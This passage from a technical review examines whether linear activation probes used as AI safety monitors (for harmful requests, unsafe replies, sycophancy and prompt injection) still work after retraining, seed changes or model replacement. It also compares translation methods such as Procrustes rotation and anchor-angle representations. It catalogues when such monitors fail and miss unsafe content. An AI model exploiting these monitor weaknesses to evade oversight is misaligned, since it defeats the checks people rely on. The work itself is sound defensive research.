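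The submodel probe may also be stable because its first layer receives the output of the model's embedding layer, which identifies the words in the question. The probe could therefore learn which questions are hard for models in general, and this changes little during training. One of the paper's tests suggests that it does. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the checkpoint at step 800,000, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe still ranked the questions well, with its AUC falling only from 0.789 to 0.760, but it predicted a fall in the average score from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the real one. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, so we can't tell how much of the 0.75 comes from the activations. Its claim that the link between activations and correctness is an "invariant property" of the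 architecture goes well beyond this evidence.

The study also provides little evidence about the linear probes used as safety monitors. Its linear probe averaged only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

Even the submodel probe's predicted probabilities got worse. On Apertus, its mean squared error rose from 0.080 at step 400,000 to 0.138 at the final checkpoint. A retrained probe had an error of 0.109 at that checkpoint, so about half of the increase comes from keeping the probe frozen. The other half would have occurred even with retraining, because the labels are each checkpoint's own successes, which change as the model learns.

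These tests also skip early training, when activations seem to move most. The first OLMo probe comes from about a seventh of the way through the run. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-70m, a small open model. A feature dictionary explained 91% of the variance at its own checkpoint, but at the other checkpoint its reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean. A fitted rotation raised the explained variance there to 73%. The size of that rotation implies an average cosine of 0.72 between a coordinate axis and its rotated counterpart.

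van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained probes at successive Pythia checkpoints and measured the angle between them. The angle was largest from about step 1,000 to step 10,000, then shrank to about 20° by the end of training. A probe from a late checkpoint should therefore be safer to keep than one from an early checkpoint.

### Why independent runs need not share coordinates

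A network can compute the same function with its internal coordinates in a different order. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), output = h₁ + 3h₂

Now swap the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them:

h₁ = max(0, −x), h₂ = max(0, x), output = 3h₁ + h₂

Call these networks A and B. A probe trained on A to detect positive inputs could use the score h₁ − h₂.

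| Input | A: (h₁, h₂) | A: output | Probe on A | B: (h₁, h₂) | B: output | Frozen probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | (0, 1) | 3 | −1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| −2 | (0, 2) | 6 | −2 | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 |

Networks A and B produce identical outputs, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. But the probe's AUC is 1.0 on A and 0 on B. Swapping the probe's two weights as well would restore its AUC to 1.0 on B.

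If the hidden layer is linear, any rotation works in the same way. Let h = Wx and let the output be a·h. Replace W with QW and a with Qa, where Q is a rotation. The new output is

(Qa)·(QWx) = a·(Wx)

which is the old one. The max(0, ·) units in the example don't allow this, because the function acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation mixes coordinates. The vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer is closer to the linear case. Each layer reads it and adds to it through matrices, and these can absorb Q. Transformers also rescale this vector by its length, but a rotation doesn't change the length. (The rescaling often includes a learned factor for each coordinate, which has to be folded into the neighbouring matrices first.)

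Training from random weights does not favor any order of the units, so two runs can learn the same things but store them in different units.

Bakker and Louizos measured how much worse a real probe performs when its input coordinates are in the wrong order. Their anchored probes use an input's angles to a fixed list of example prompts, and they shuffled that list for the new model only. Average AUC across pairs of models fell from 0.812 to 0.524 on one dataset and from 0.816 to 0.582 on another. When they applied the same shuffle to the stored means, the standard deviations and the probe's weights, they recovered the original predictions exactly. The shuffled coordinates were angles to prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to hidden units.

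Two models can therefore represent the same texts as similar even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) makes this distinction for two languages inside one model. Shared structure in the languages was enough to produce similar geometry, but a probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the model's training data also mixed the two.

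### What differs between seeds

No published study seems to have applied a frozen probe across pretraining seeds. The closest evidence is McCann's test of feature dictionaries on nine Pythia-70m models, each trained from a different seed. A dictionary feature is a reasonable stand-in for a probe because its response depends on a weighted sum of the activation.

From the middle layers onward, a dictionary from one seed reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than the mean activation would. Its features also responded to different tokens in the two models, with an average correlation of 0.01 to 0.08 depending on the layer. The rotations fitted between seeds were as large as random ones. The average cosine between old and new axes was 0.0006, compared with 0.72 between the two checkpoints of one run. Reordering the coordinates explained hardly any of the difference.

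If two models of width 512 differ by a random rotation, a frozen probe's weights typically have a cosine of only 0.035 with the correct direction for the new model. By the cosine rule for round clouds, the frozen probe would then typically score between 0.48 and 0.52, even where a retrained probe reaches 0.95.

McCann argues that independently trained transformers compute the same function up to a rotation, but the evidence is weaker than the claim. After a fitted rotation, a dictionary from one seed explained 85% to 99% of the variance in another seed's activations. Such good reconstruction may require little more than matching the activations' mean and covariance, because in his smaller test network, dictionaries also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that matched on both. The correlation between individual features is a stricter test, and it rose only to 0.25–0.44 after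 rotation. A rotation therefore recovers part of what a probe would need, at least in models this small.

The models' behaviour also differs between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared ten seeds for each size. Average accuracy was nearly the same for all seeds except two at the largest size, where training was unstable. Individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement with the first seed, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for identical answers), settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test, this means two models give the same answer to roughly 62% of questions. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the study can't separate their effects.

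Van der Wal and colleagues also trained new probes on each seed for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and sentiment. The probes scored similarly across seeds, and the paper concludes that the representations stay similar too. The scores show that the information a retrained probe needs is present in each seed, but they don't show that it is in the same coordinates, since every seed had its own probe.

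Older work found the same pattern of stable averages and unstable details. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models trained from different random seeds can score equally on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, in applications from medical imaging to language. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released 25 copies of the language model BERT pretrained from different seeds, found that gender bias also varied by seed. The average bias scores for the pretraining seeds were 0.45 ± 0.11, and the spread would have been about 0.05 if the seed had made no difference.

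*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The predictions of larger models became more similar late in training, but those of smaller models never did. Models also agreed more on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. Safety probes mostly concern content, so models from different seeds may differ more in what these probes detect than an average over all tokens suggests.

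### Changing only the data

A routine refresh would keep the architecture, training recipe and random seed, and change only the training text. No study seems to have isolated such an update in a current language model and tested a frozen probe on it. The outcome is hard to predict because the two runs would start from identical weights, which might keep their coordinates partly aligned, but would see different text from the first step.

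The closest experiment is old and uses retrained classifiers. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) trained word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, on copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018. They used the same seeds for both years, trained a separate classifier on each set of embeddings, and counted how often the two classifiers disagreed. With 1% more training data, 15% of predictions on a sentiment task could change. The task has only positive and negative labels, so one classifier must be wrong whenever the two disagree, and at 15% disagreement their error rates must add up to at least 15%.

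Larger embeddings were more stable. Each doubling of the memory per word, through more coordinates or more bits per coordinate, lowered disagreement by about 1.3 percentage points until the benefit levelled off. The pattern was similar but noisier for small three-layer versions of BERT.

Leszczynski and colleagues also rotated each pair of embeddings into alignment before training the classifiers, because this had reduced disagreement in early experiments. The rotation would have changed nothing if the coordinates had already matched, so using a shared seed apparently did not keep the coordinates the same. That result may not carry over to large transformers.

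The 15% matters to deployers because retraining itself can change the decision on many individual texts, even when it restores the probe's overall accuracy.

### Training the new model to stay compatible

Retraining every classifier is also slow. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes an industrial system in which moving all the dependent models to a new embedding version often takes months. *Backward-compatible training* avoids this by training the new embedding model to work with the old classifier.

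Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, introduced the method for face recognition. A face-search system stores an embedding for every known photo and compares new photos with them. After a model update, the operator normally has to recompute the whole store. Shen and colleagues instead trained the new model with this loss:

L = L(c_new, φ_new; D_new) + λ · L(c_old, φ_new; D_old)

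φ_new is the new embedding model, c_new and c_old are the new and old classifiers, and D_new and D_old are the new and old training images. L(c, φ; D) is the ordinary classification loss when classifier c is applied to φ's embeddings of the images D. The first term is the usual training loss. The second is the loss when the old classifier is applied to the new embeddings. The old classifier's weights stay fixed, so training can reduce this term only by changing the embeddings. λ sets the weight given to compatibility.

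Strictly, compatibility is a condition on distances. For two photos of the same person, the new embedding of one must be at least as close to the old embedding of the other as the two old embeddings were to each other. For photos of different people, it must be at least as far away. Checking every pair is impractical, so the working test compares accuracies:

M(new queries, old store) > M(old queries, old store)

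where M is the system's accuracy. A new model passes if it works better with the old store than the old model did.

In the main experiment, the old model was trained on half the people in a dataset of 59,000 celebrities, and the new models were trained on all of them. The verification score is the percentage of true matches accepted when one in 10,000 non-matching pairs is wrongly accepted. The search score is the percentage of people correctly identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

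| How the new model was trained | Verification, old store | Search, old store | Verification, recomputed store | Search, recomputed store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update (old model) | 77.9 | 59.3 | – | – |
| Independently | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 76.9 |
| With a penalty on distance from old embeddings | 3.1 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Old classifier's loss on old images | 80.3 | 67.2 | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| Old classifier's loss on all images | 80.6 | 70.7 | 85.6 | 74.4 |

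The independently trained model had the best results of any model when the store was recomputed, but it scored exactly zero when used with the old store. That zero is partly due to the strict false-positive limits. In a test on recognising people across cameras, which used a measure without such a limit, mixing old and independently trained embeddings scored 26.7, compared with 42.9 for the old model alone. The two models in that test may also have had more in common, such as the same pretrained starting weights.

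Compatible training passed the test but lost a little accuracy. With a recomputed store, the basic version scored 1.6 points lower in verification and 3.0 lower in search, so the abstract's phrase "without sacrificing accuracy" slightly overstates the result. The loss is larger for an operator who keeps the old store, because the basic version then achieved only 26% of the possible improvement in verification and 45% in search.

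It also failed when the old and new models were trained with very different loss functions, and when the new embeddings could not contain negative numbers. In the second case, verification fell to 34.7.

Compatibility is harder to maintain over repeated updates. In *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026) adapted several methods to image models that learn new classes in stages. After one update, Shen's method passed the compatibility test on all three datasets. After 30 updates, at most 8% of the pairs of old and new versions passed.

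Their own method uses a classifier that is fixed before any training. It assigns every class, including classes that don't exist yet, its own direction, with all directions equally far apart. Each version of the model then learns to place a class's images along that class's direction. A second loss term keeps each image's new embedding close to its previous one. After 30 updates, 49% to 77% of pairs passed.

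The preset directions can reduce accuracy early on. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy with preset directions, averaged over all combinations of versions, was 41.6% after one update, compared with 46.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. After 30 updates, the preset directions were more accurate, at 42.0% compared with 38.5%.

Twice during the 30 updates, Biondi and colleagues also replaced the model with one trained from scratch. Under their method 65% of pairs still passed, while under Shen's none did. This comparison favours the fixed classifier, because the replacement shares it with the earlier versions. For Shen's method, the replacement seems to have been trained independently, with no loss term to make it compatible.

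All of this requires control over the new model's training. As *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) points out, developers can't apply compatible training to a model that already exists. They can instead fit a map between the finished models, but *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that for document search, such maps mostly do worse than keeping the old model.

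A language-model developer could use Shen's loss for a safety probe by adding the frozen probe's error on labelled texts to the training objective. This would constrain the embedding less than it did in face recognition, where the old classifier had a weight vector for each of roughly 30,000 people in an embedding of only 128 coordinates, so keeping it accurate constrained the whole embedding. A probe for harmful requests has a single weight vector, so keeping it accurate would constrain only one direction out of thousands. That should do little harm to the model, but it would not help any other probe.

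## Replacement by a model with a different architecture

A probe trained on one model usually can't run on a replacement from another family. It has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and the number of coordinates varies from 2,560 in Qwen3-4B to 3,840 in Gemma-4-12B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The number of layers changes too, so it is unclear which layer of the new model corresponds to the one the probe was trained on. Even if two models have the same number of coordinates, those coordinates don't correspond, because each model started from its own random weights.

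Two methods can translate between the models' embeddings using only unlabelled anchor texts. In the better results for either method, probes keep most of their accuracy when the label describes the prompt, but they are much less reliable when it describes what the new model does.

### Two models of the same width

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe from one will run on the other unchanged. Bakker and Louizos tried this in both directions on three kinds of task:

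- **Trivia.** The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the probe predicts either the correct option or the one the model will choose.
- **Safety question.** The model decides in an A/B question whether a stored exchange is safe, and the probe again predicts the correct letter or the model's own.
- **Safety of replies.** The probe reads the model's reply to a request and predicts whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, would label the exchange unsafe.

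The table compares the unchanged probes with anchored probes, which use angles to anchor texts in place of raw coordinates.

| Task | Average AUC, unchanged probe | Average AUC, anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.480 | 0.940 |
| Safety question | 0.639 | 0.843 |
| Safety of replies | 0.497 | 0.744 |

The 0.639 probably isn't a partial success. It comes mostly from predicting the model's own letter, where the standard errors over three seeds were as large as 0.14. In the trivia tests, one unchanged probe averaged 0.196, far below chance. If two classes differ along many directions, an unrelated weight vector will often separate them to some extent, but which class gets the higher scores is a matter of luck.

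### Rotating the new model onto the old one

*Orthogonal Procrustes* finds the rotation (or reflection) that best matches the anchor texts in the two models. Let a_j be the old model's activation for anchor text j and b_j the new model's, each with the average over all anchors subtracted. The method picks the matrix R that solves

minimise Σ_j ‖a_j − R b_j‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I means that R preserves all lengths and angles. Expanding each squared distance gives

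‖a_j‖² + ‖b_j‖² − 2 a_j·(R b_j)

The first two terms don't depend on R, so the best R is the one that maximises the sum of a_j·(R b_j). To find it, collect the anchors in one matrix, C = Σ_j a_j b_jᵀ, and compute its singular value decomposition:

C = UΣVᵀ

U and V are orthogonal matrices, and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The sum to maximise is the trace of ΣVᵀRᵀU. Since VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when it is the identity matrix. This gives

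R = UVᵀ

Here is an invented example with four anchors in two dimensions:

| Anchor | Old model | New model | New model after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1.5, 0) | (0, −1.5) |

The four products a_j b_jᵀ sum to a matrix C with rows (0, 8) and (−3, 0). Its decomposition has U = I, singular values 8 and 3, and a Vᵀ with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R therefore equals Vᵀ, which rotates every vector 90° clockwise. Anchors 1 and 2 then match exactly, but anchors 3 and 4 end up too far from the origin because a rotation can't shorten vectors.

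Suppose the old probe has weights w = (1, 2) and a new text has the activation (−1, −1) in the new model. Without the rotation, the probe would score the text −3. The rotation moves the activation to (−1, 1), which scores 1. Instead of rotating every activation, the owner can rotate the weights once to get Rᵀw = (−2, 1), which also gives (−1, −1) a score of 1. The translated probe is an ordinary linear probe on the new model and takes no more compute to run.

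If the widths differ, the same calculation gives a rectangular R. With 600 anchors, R covers at most 599 directions and discards any part of the probe outside them.

### Describing a text by its angles to other texts

*Relative representations* avoid matching coordinates at all. They describe each text by how far it lies from each of k anchor texts, measured as an angle within one model:

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(a_k))], where θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

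Here h(x) is the model's activation for text x, and a₁ to a_k are now the anchor texts themselves. The result has k numbers regardless of the model's width, and the third number always corresponds to the third anchor. The owner trains the probe on these numbers, computed from the old model, and later runs the anchors and the inputs through the new model.

In the example, the new text at (−1, −1) makes angles of 135°, 45°, 45° and 135° with the new model's anchors, and the point (−1, 1) makes the same four angles with the old model's anchors. Rotating or rescaling all activations does not change the angles, but adding a constant vector to every activation does. Procrustes removes this offset by subtracting the anchor average, while the basic relative representation does not remove it.

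In their main experiments, Bakker and Louizos joined the activations of all layers before computing the angles, so they did not have to decide which layers correspond. For their fine-tuning tests, they built global probes from six layers.

### How well rotated probes work

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) contains the broadest test of the rotation. It covers six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gives 30 ordered pairs of an old and a new model. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, chosen because they are unrelated to the probes' tasks. The probes read the last token at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

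In the study's four main tasks, the probe has to recognise harmful requests in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, unsafe prompts in XSTest (after training on a different dataset, JailbreakBench), true answers in TruthfulQA, and hard problems in MATH-500. The table gives median AUCs for mean-difference probes, first for 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models and then for the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo.

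| Task | Retrained, 12 pairs | Transferred, 12 pairs | Retention | Transferred, 18 pairs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 | 99.0% |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.965 | 96.5% |
| MATH-500 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.765 | 94.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.805 | 86.6% |

A probe can thus move to an unrelated model and lose almost no performance on harmful or unsafe prompts, even though the rotation was fitted without any such prompts. The MATH-500 figure is less impressive because it is 95% of a weak probe's performance. The TruthfulQA figure depends on the reference. Retention is 74% when measured against a retrained logistic regression, which does better on that task than a retrained mean-difference probe.

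Retention also depends on the layer. At 50% depth instead of 60%, retention over the first 12 pairs was only 59% on TruthfulQA but stayed above 96% on the other three tasks.

Better anchors can make up for some losses. In one test, the probes learned to detect prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions) from one dataset and were tested on another. With SQuAD sentences as anchors, a transferred logistic probe scored 0.835, compared with 0.944 for a retrained one. When Alpman and Altun replaced those sentences with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages, the transferred probe also scored 0.944. Using unlabelled prompts from the test's own domain raised its score to 0.956, but this further gain means little because the test has only 116 prompts. The gain from mixed anchors is large, and mean-difference probes also improved with them, from 0.781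 to 0.887.

Owners will replace their models more than once, so it matters whether errors build up across transfers. Alpman and Altun transferred probes through an intermediate model, fitting each of the two rotations on a separate set of 600 sentences. The median chain kept 96% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUC of a direct transfer, depending on the task. The worst chain kept only 47%, so an owner can't assume that a second transfer will work because the first one did.

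### When the label depends on the new model

In all these tasks the label depends only on the text, so it is the same for both models. In *Sycophancy*, however, Alpman and Altun labeled a prompt positive if the model changed its answer to agree with the user, so the same prompt can have different labels for different models. Over 12 pairs, logistic probes had an AUC of 0.82 when retrained and 0.62 when transferred, while mean-difference probes had 0.78 and 0.71.

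There are two possible causes. The rotation may carry the probe over badly, or the probe may still predict what the old model would do, which is no longer the right answer. To separate them, Alpman and Altun also scored the old probe on the old model's activations against the new model's labels:

| Mean-difference probe | All 300 prompts | Counter-bias prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old labels | 0.781 | 0.913 |
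| Old model, new model's labels | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| New model, new model's labels | 0.707 | 0.798 |

The counter-bias prompts seem to be those in which the user contradicts the answer that both models would otherwise give. On these prompts, almost all of the loss comes from changed labels, because the two models behave the same way on only 70% of them. The paper's conclusion stresses this result, but on the full set of prompts, 69% of the loss comes from the transfer itself. That estimate is uncertain because the interval for the transfer loss barely excludes zero, and the data cover only 32 distinct claims and four models. Still, no map between activations can fix changed labels, so an owner who wants to know what the new model will do needs labels from that model.

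### Why a closer fit to the anchors can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun compared a rotation, which is a restrictive map, with more flexible maps, including penalised linear maps (ridge regression) and small neural networks. With 20,000 SQuAD sentences as anchors, every flexible map predicted the old model's activations better than the rotation did but transferred probes worse.

| Map | Variance explained, held-out anchors | Cosine with new class direction | AUC, four tasks |
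|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one scale factor | 0.41 | 0.434 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus neural network | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.877 |
| Neural network alone | 0.63 | 0.065 | 0.852 |
| Ridge regression | 0.65 | 0.086 | 0.871 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.141 | 0.875 |

The cosine column gives the cosine similarity between the translated probe's direction and the new model's own class direction. Whitened rotation, which equalises the variance of all directions before rotating, had the same problem in a test with 600 anchors.

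The explanation is that regression shrinks directions in the old model that the new activations predict poorly, because predicting close to the average limits its errors there. Neutral text varies mainly in a few directions, with 97% of the SQuAD anchors' variance in the top quarter. Ridge regression kept 88% of the length in those directions but only 12% of the length in the bottom quarter. This shrinkage hardly affects the fit to SQuAD sentences, but a probe may need the directions that shrink. About 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared weight and about 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's lie outside the top quarter.

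Suppose two classes of prompt differ by 1 unit along a direction in which neutral text varies a lot and by 2 units along a direction in which it varies little. Within each class, prompts have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. A mean-difference probe has weights (1, 2). A rotation preserves these weights, so the class separation is √5 = 2.24 and the AUC is 0.94. Ridge regression changes the weights to about (0.88, 0.25), which reduces the separation to 1.50 and the AUC to 0.86.

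Ridge regression cut the cosine with the class direction to a fifth of the rotation's value, but it reduced the class separation by only about 10%, from 2.17 to 1.96. The cosine greatly overstates the damage, as the rotation angle did after distillation.

The claim in the paper's title, that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer, is well supported for neutral anchors but less clearly so for anchors that resemble the task. Alpman and Altun also tried *score distillation*, in which a ridge regression learns to predict the old probe's scores directly from the new activations. For a given penalty, this is mathematically the same as applying a ridge map and then the old probe. Score distillation scored 0.034 lower than the rotation on SQuAD anchors, but about the same on unlabelled prompts from the task's own domain (0.903 against 0.902 for the rotation). The rotation therefore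 seems to do better because it preserves directions that the anchors don't cover, and it loses this advantage when the anchors do cover them.

Shire and Kim's results after LoRA fine-tuning support the same conclusion, since false-alarm rates went wrong more often with ridge maps than with orthogonal ones.

### Why mean-difference probes transfer best

The choice of probe made more difference than the choice of map. With 600 SQuAD anchors, mean-difference probes beat logistic regression by 0.054 AUC on average over the four core tasks. Alpman and Altun examined this with a family of probes that runs from one extreme to the other:

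w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹δ, where Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ_W + γvI

Here δ is the class direction, Σ_W is the covariance of activations within a class, and v is the average variance per coordinate. At γ = 1, the matrix is a multiple of the identity and w is the mean-difference probe. Near γ = 0, the probe divides by the variance in each direction, which gives low-variance directions large weights. Logistic regression with a weak penalty behaves similarly.

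In an invented case with two directions, the class means differ by 1 in the first direction and by 0.1 in the second, with within-class variances of 1 and 0.01. The mean-difference probe has weights (1, 0.1) and almost ignores the second direction. At γ = 0 the weights are (1, 10), which make full use of it and raise the AUC on the old model from 0.76 to 0.84. If the second direction carries no class signal after transfer, the probe with weights (1, 10) falls to 0.69 because it multiplies pure noise by 10, while the mean-difference probe stays at 0.76.

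The measurements over the first 12 pairs follow this pattern. Each cell gives the transferred probe's AUC and then the retrained one's.

| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.940 / 0.965 | 0.964 / 0.974 | 0.978 / 0.980 |
| XSTest | 0.866 / 0.916 | 0.898 / 0.937 | 0.970 / 0.976 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 / 0.853 | 0.739 / 0.929 | 0.824 / 0.873 |
| MATH-500 | 0.608 / 0.736 | 0.614 / 0.750 | 0.776 / 0.787 |

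The TruthfulQA results show most clearly that the best probe for the old model is not the best one to transfer. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 makes the retrained probe worse and the transferred probe better. On XSTest, the retrained probe improves too, so part of the transferred probe's gain is unrelated to transfer.

Two further measurements support the explanation. High-variance directions matched better between models than low-variance ones, on every task and for every pair of models. Low-variance directions are also hard to estimate even within one model. Probes trained on two halves of the same data had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18 at γ = 0.3, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 at γ = 1.

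More training data did not close the gap between the retrained and transferred probes on any of the four tasks. Alpman and Altun had predicted that it would, as it should if estimation noise were the only cause. On TruthfulQA with γ = 0.1, going from 30 training examples to 300 raised the retrained probe's AUC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred probe's from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra data apparently helped the probe learn features specific to the old model. Tuning a probe's penalty for accuracy on the old model, which is the normal procedure, therefore tends to leave the penalty too weak for transfer.

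The prompt-injection test is an exception to the rule, because logistic regression transferred better there. It transferred worse on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, but the difference is small enough to be chance after accounting for the pairs being drawn from only six models.

### False alarms, and how many labels a transfer is worth

Alpman and Altun also measured recall on XSTest at a fixed false-alarm rate. They chose a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on half of the 250 safe prompts, checked it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

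| Probe | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Retrained, mean-difference | 86.0% |
| Transferred, mean-difference | 81.1% |
| Retrained, logistic | 80.5% |
| Transferred, logistic | 50.7% |

The transferred mean-difference probe loses five percentage points but still matches a retrained logistic probe. It catches about 70% of unsafe prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The transferred logistic probe misses half of the unsafe prompts, despite an AUC of about 0.9.

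The threshold has to be set on safe prompts similar to those the monitor will process. A threshold set on harmless prompts from another dataset gave a 31% false-alarm rate on XSTest. The retrained probe's rate was 27%, so the high rate comes from the change of dataset rather than the change of model. Even with the right kind of prompts, 125 is a small sample. The false-alarm rate was typically 5%, but it exceeded 10% in one split out of 20.

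A probe's owner could instead label some texts and train a new probe. Alpman and Altun estimated how many labelled examples a retrained probe needs to match a transferred one: at most 4 for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. These estimates are rough, and a second run gave 6, 28, 13 and 53. If the owner has probes on several old models, averaging their translated versions raises the number of examples needed to more than 64 for hh-rlhf and MATH-500, but only to 6 for XSTest and 27 for TruthfulQA.

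A few dozen labels is not much. If the original training texts still exist, running them through the new model and retraining takes little compute and usually works better, as Alpman and Altun say. Transfer is for when the texts are gone, private, or owned by another company. It still requires some labels, since someone has to confirm that the prompts used to set the threshold are safe.

### Transfer by angles

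Bakker and Louizos tested relative representations on six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and used a separate group of four models for mathematics. Most of their labels depend on the monitored model. In the safety task, the model writes the reply that Llama Guard judges. In the mathematics task, after 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct. In the trivia rows below, the probe predicts which of two options is correct.

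| Task | Retrained, raw coordinates | Retrained, angles | Transferred | Transferred, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Trivia: MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Trivia: TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Safety of replies: BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Safety of replies: Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
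| Correctness on MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

"Best source" means that the owner has probes on several old models and uses the one that transfers best. This choice requires no labels from the new model.

Describing texts by angles lowers performance only slightly by itself, as the first two columns show. The abstract's figure of 85% or more is correct for average retention, but retention is 81% on BeaverTails and only 59% on two-option TruthfulQA.

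Most of the TruthfulQA loss comes from one new model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answers only 56% of the questions correctly. Probes from the other models averaged 0.464 on it, although a retrained probe worked well. Across all trivia tests, a new model's accuracy correlated almost perfectly with how well probes transferred to it (rank correlation 0.976). One possible reason is that the transferred probe partly detects which option the model is about to choose, a signal that transfers almost perfectly (0.983 to 0.999). Such a probe would work on a model that is usually right, because the chosen option is usually the correct one, but would fail on a model that is often wrong.

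Within one model family, a probe transferred well from a small model to a large one, but not from the large model to the small one. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on the 70-billion version, close to the 0.960 of a probe retrained on the larger model. A probe transferred from the 70-billion model to the 1-billion model performed at chance (0.505).

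The harder test is a new model from outside the group used to develop the method:

| Task | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, correct option | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Safety of replies: Toxic-chat | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Safety of replies: BeaverTails | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Correctness on MATH-500 | – | – | 0.524 |

Trivia probes transferred as well as before, but the safety probes mostly did not. The BeaverTails figures are very noisy because these models gave unsafe replies to only 1% to 5% of the prompts, leaving an average of two to ten unsafe examples in a test set of 200. One of the three OLMo-3 test sets had none. The mathematics result is clearer. A probe retrained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787, so the model does encode the information, but the transferred probe can't use it. GPT-OSS is the only model in that test that routes each token through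 a few of many expert subnetworks, but Bakker and Louizos can't tell whether this caused the poor transfer.

An owner who has not yet labelled any data can hardly predict such failures from how closely the two models agree on the distances between anchors. The rank correlation between this agreement and the AUC of the transferred probes was 0.15.

### Which remedy is better

Alpman and Altun ran the method of Bakker and Louizos on their own models and tasks, and the rotation won by a wide margin.

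| Method | Median AUC, four tasks | XSTest recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, mean-difference | 0.878 | 81.1% |
| Rotation, logistic | 0.820 | 50.7% |
| Similarities at one layer, logistic | 0.748 | 23.5% |
| Angles over all layers, logistic | 0.712 | 6.2% |
| Angles over all layers, mean-difference | 0.706 | 40.6% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the good transfers in the original paper, and the most likely reason is the choice of anchors. Bakker and Louizos take theirs from the task's training data, so they compare requests with other requests. In the rerun, both methods had to use SQuAD sentences as anchors. That probably hurts angles more than it hurts a rotation, because the angles are the probe's only input and are sensitive to an offset between the anchors and the task's texts. Alpman and Altun attribute their worst result with anchor similarities to such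 an offset. They got an AUC of 0.43 on prompt injection, which rose to 0.61 when they subtracted the anchor average.

Joining the layers also causes part of the problem. Some layers' activations have much larger norms than others, and the pattern varies between architectures. Scaling each layer's activations to the same norm before joining them raised the all-layer logistic result from 0.712 to 0.735.

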